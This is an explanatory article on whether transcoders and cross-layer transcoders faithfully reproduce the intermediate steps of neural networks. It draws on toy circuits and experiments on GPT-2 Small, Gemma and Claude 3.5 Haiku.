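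Matching the Jacobian isn't a complete solution, because a transcoder can lower the penalty by adding features that are barely active but have very large weights. A perfect match may not be desirable either. If a network spreads one concept over ten units, these units also carry parts of other concepts, so the Jacobian contains small effects that Olah thinks a simpler description should leave out.

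### Matching every step

Olah also suggests that the problem may be limited because researchers replace a network one step at a time, and each transcoder has to produce the state the original reached after that step. Many algorithms can sort a list, but if two of them have the same contents in memory after every step, they are probably the same algorithm.

The circuits $M$ and $M^*$ show how this helps. $M$ can imitate the outputs of $M^*$ perfectly. But an imitation that also had to match the middle units of $M^*$ would have to produce $D_1$ and $D_2$ and then compute the answer from them. Since all four combinations of their values occur, its second step would have to copy $D_2$, as the second step of $M^*$ does. It could still compute $D_2$ from the inputs differently. The transcoder in Olah's example also departs from the target within a single step.

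Cross-layer transcoders have less of this protection. They must match the output of every MLP, but a feature at the first layer can write to all of these outputs, so they don't have to compute later outputs from earlier ones.

Ameisen and colleagues report a possible case of a replacement model reaching a network's answer by other steps. They asked a language model to complete the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to". With an ordinary transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a path through seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them to features in the first layer, which made the graph much easier to read. But the longer graph also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds reinforced each other. The shorter graph doesn't show this interaction, so the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful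 if the interaction happens in the original network.

### Two steps turned into one

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, shows the same thing happening in a network whose steps the researchers had set by hand. The network takes four inputs, each 1 or $-1$, and reports whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. Its first layer compares the members of each pair:

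$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

Its second layer combines the results:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

If $a$ and $c$ are 1 and $b$ and $d$ are $-1$, then $e$ and $g$ are 1, $f$ and $h$ are 0, and $i$ is 1. If only one pair differs, $e + f + g + h$ is 1 and $i$ is 0.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough penalty for activity, it reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. It had one first-layer feature for each of the four inputs on which both pairs differ. Each of these features wrote the values of $e$ to $h$ into the first layer's output and the value of $i$ into the second layer's output. Other first-layer features handled the pairs that match. Ordinary transcoders trained on the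 same network learned second-layer features that read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the original network's second layer does.

If we force $e$ to 0 on the input above, the original computes $0 + 1 - 1 = 0$, so $i$ becomes 0. In the cross-layer transcoder, the feature that writes $i$ reads only the four inputs, so $i$ would stay at 1. The original is organised like $M$, where a later step combines the comparisons, and its replacement like $M^*$, where the answer doesn't depend on an intermediate result.

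Training rewards this because of how it counts activity. In *Circuit Tracing*, the penalty for a feature with activity $a_i$ is proportional to

$$\tanh(c\, \lVert w_i \rVert\, a_i)$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\lVert w_i \rVert$ is the length of everything the feature writes, with its contributions to all layers joined into one vector. Suppose $c\,a_i = 1$ and each contribution has length 1. Two features that write to one layer each cost $2 \tanh(1) = 1.52$. One feature that writes to both layers has a joined vector of length $\sqrt{2}$ and costs only $\tanh(1.41) = 0.89$. With ten layers, the separate features would cost 7.6 and the single feature 1.00. Once a feature is active, writing to further layers is almost free.

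A single step needs far more features than a series of steps, because it has to handle every combination separately. With 16 inputs the extra features are easy to find, but a language model faces too many combinations to list them all. However, the penalty applies only to the features that are active at any moment, so having many inactive ones does not increase it. We should therefore expect language models to fall somewhere in between, with single-step shortcuts for combinations that occur often.

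The researchers propose changing the penalty so that it applies separately to each layer a feature writes to. They also suggest limiting features to writing to the next few layers, which would prevent long jumps but still allow short ones.

### What happens in real language models

The same study looked for signs of these shortcuts in GPT-2 Small. In a cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas ordinary transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers at every layer. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to an answer in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers. In the graphs from ordinary transcoders, all layers contributed about equally. The Gemma comparison is weaker because different teams trained the two kinds of transcoder.

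The researchers also examined how Gemma completes the MIT licence, a standard text attached to free software, at a point where it lists what users may do and the next word is "sell". The cross-layer graph suggests that the model has memorised the passage and looks up the answer from the words in it. The ordinary graph contains features for words related to selling and others for lists of verbs in the present tense, which together favour "sell". When the researchers suppressed the verb features in the original network, it predicted "selling" instead. Suppressing them in a made-up licence also shifted the predictions from the present tense to forms such as "publishing". The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer transcoder.

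The interventions changed the original network's answer, which is good evidence that the network uses something like the verb features. They don't show that the rest of the ordinary graph is right. Nobody knows the true circuit, and a transcoder for each layer may add intermediate steps that the network doesn't have.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, raise doubts about ordinary transcoders as well. They found that many transcoder features are close copies of single units in the original MLP. In the later layers of the models they studied, these copies often accounted for about half or more of all feature activity, though they were a much smaller share of the features.

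They then compared Jacobians in Gemma 3 4B, with a perfect match scoring 1. The whole transcoder scored about 0.3, as did the copies alone, while all the other features together scored about 0.05. The other features also tended to change when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start. In one test with about 32,000 features, 9,800 reappeared in the second transcoder, and 7,600 of these were copies of single units.

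Researchers introduced transcoders to replace MLP units that seemed impossible to interpret. But Shabalin and Piotrowski matched the original network's predictions better than transcoders did by keeping only the most active units in each MLP and training a small correction. The transcoders reconstructed the MLPs' outputs more accurately, so some of what they had learned apparently made no difference to the network's predictions.

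Features other than the copies may also be real. The Jacobian measures the effects of very small changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test whether these features predict the effects of larger interventions. They also describe a case in which a transcoder was useful. Gemma had no single unit for the colour red, but some transcoder features combined two to four units and responded to red alone.

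Evidence from a network with known features is more favourable. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which learn features that reconstruct a layer's activity from that same activity. The directions the transcoder wrote to had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true ones, compared with 0.47 for the autoencoder's. These figures correspond to angles of about 45 and 62 degrees, so the transcoder was clearly closer but still imprecise. The study explains that a transcoder has to reproduce what the MLP does to its input, which rules out some convenient but unfaithful features.

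The problem seems to be worse when features write across layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that, in two cross-layer transcoders, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any unit in the original network. They call this result preliminary. A feature that combines many units could also be faithful without resembling any one of them.

### Whether unusual inputs would expose the difference

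A replacement that uses the wrong steps may fail on inputs unlike its training data, as the transcoder for absolute values did when a number changed from 1 to 0.9. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) reported such failures in simpler replacements before cross-layer transcoders existed. The researchers trained transformers to complete computer code and strings of balanced brackets, then simplified the networks' internal activity by reducing its dimensions or sorting it into clusters. The simplified versions behaved more like the originals on familiar data than on several tests of systematic generalisation. They sometimes failed on new inputs that the originals handled, and sometimes did better than the originals.

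Suppose a network tracks how deeply brackets are nested, and we simplify it by sorting its activity into clusters. Brackets in the training data are never more than five deep, so we use five clusters. The simplified version then has no state for a sixth level, even if the network does. The network's record of the depth might also drift a little with every word, so that it eventually loses count in very long texts. Sorting the activity into clusters removes this drift, so the simplified version keeps giving correct answers after the network has begun to fail. Engineers who tested only the simplified version would then trust the network with texts it can't handle.

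Tests of transcoders on unfamiliar text are still rare. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested transcoders for two small language models on three kinds of new text. For GPT-2 Small, the discrepancy in prediction loss was 0.020 on company filings, 0.028 on web text from a different period and 0.047 on a benchmark of false answers. Adapting the transcoder to each kind of text, without retraining it, improved most of the scores. But the network doesn't change with the kind of text, so a replacement that has to change is a less convincing account of a single mechanism.

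Ameisen and colleagues' correction terms can show where the transcoder fails to explain the network. When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request, written in scrambled capitals, for harmful software, the graph at those words consisted almost entirely of correction terms, so the transcoder plainly couldn't explain what the network was doing with the words. However, a shortcut that happens to give the right values needs no correction, so the correction terms would not reveal it.

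Some unfaithful replacements would pass any reasonable test on new inputs. The ICML study's network was built for inputs of 1 and $-1$, but we can feed it anything in between, such as $a = 1$, $b = -0.5$, $c = 0.9$ and $d = -0.8$. The first layer then gives $e = 0.5$ and $g = 0.7$, and the second gives $i = 0.2$. We can get the same result in one step from

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$$

Three similar terms cover the remaining cases by swapping $a$ and $b$, $c$ and $d$, or both pairs. The four terms sum to $i$ for every combination of inputs from $-1$ to 1, so no test within that range can distinguish the one-step circuit from the original two-step one. Outside that range they can disagree. For example, with $a = b = 0$, $c = 2$ and $d = -1$, the original gives 1 and the one-step version gives 0.

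Two methods of multiplication can agree on every pair of whole numbers. For example, we can multiply 23 by 14 by adding 23 fourteen times, or by adding 92 (4 × 23) and 230 (10 × 23), as children learn at school. No input will show which method a calculator uses, but an error partway through the calculation can. If the calculator skips one step, the first method gives an answer that is too small by 23, while the second can give one that is too small by 230.

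A replacement that agrees with the network on every input is good enough for predicting its outputs, as $M$ was for $M^*$. But researchers can test only a small sample of the texts a language model might receive, and they study its mechanism partly to predict what it will do with the rest. They also want to change networks, for instance by removing a harmful ability, so they need to know which internal states the answer depends on.

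Researchers can still claim too much from high agreement. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model gave the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time. The paper takes this agreement to rule out a poor replacement as the only reason a type of circuit was missing. But the cross-layer transcoder for the four-input network agreed with its target 100% of the time and still lacked the target's second step.

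A better test is to interrupt the connection between the layers of the original network. In the four-input network, researchers can hide $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ from the second layer while leaving the first layer alone. The network then gives wrong outputs, which shows that it needs the intermediate step. Hiding these values is easy because each has its own place in the residual stream. In a language model, researchers first have to find the direction that carries the intermediate result, and if the replacement model has skipped that step, it has no feature to help them find that direction.
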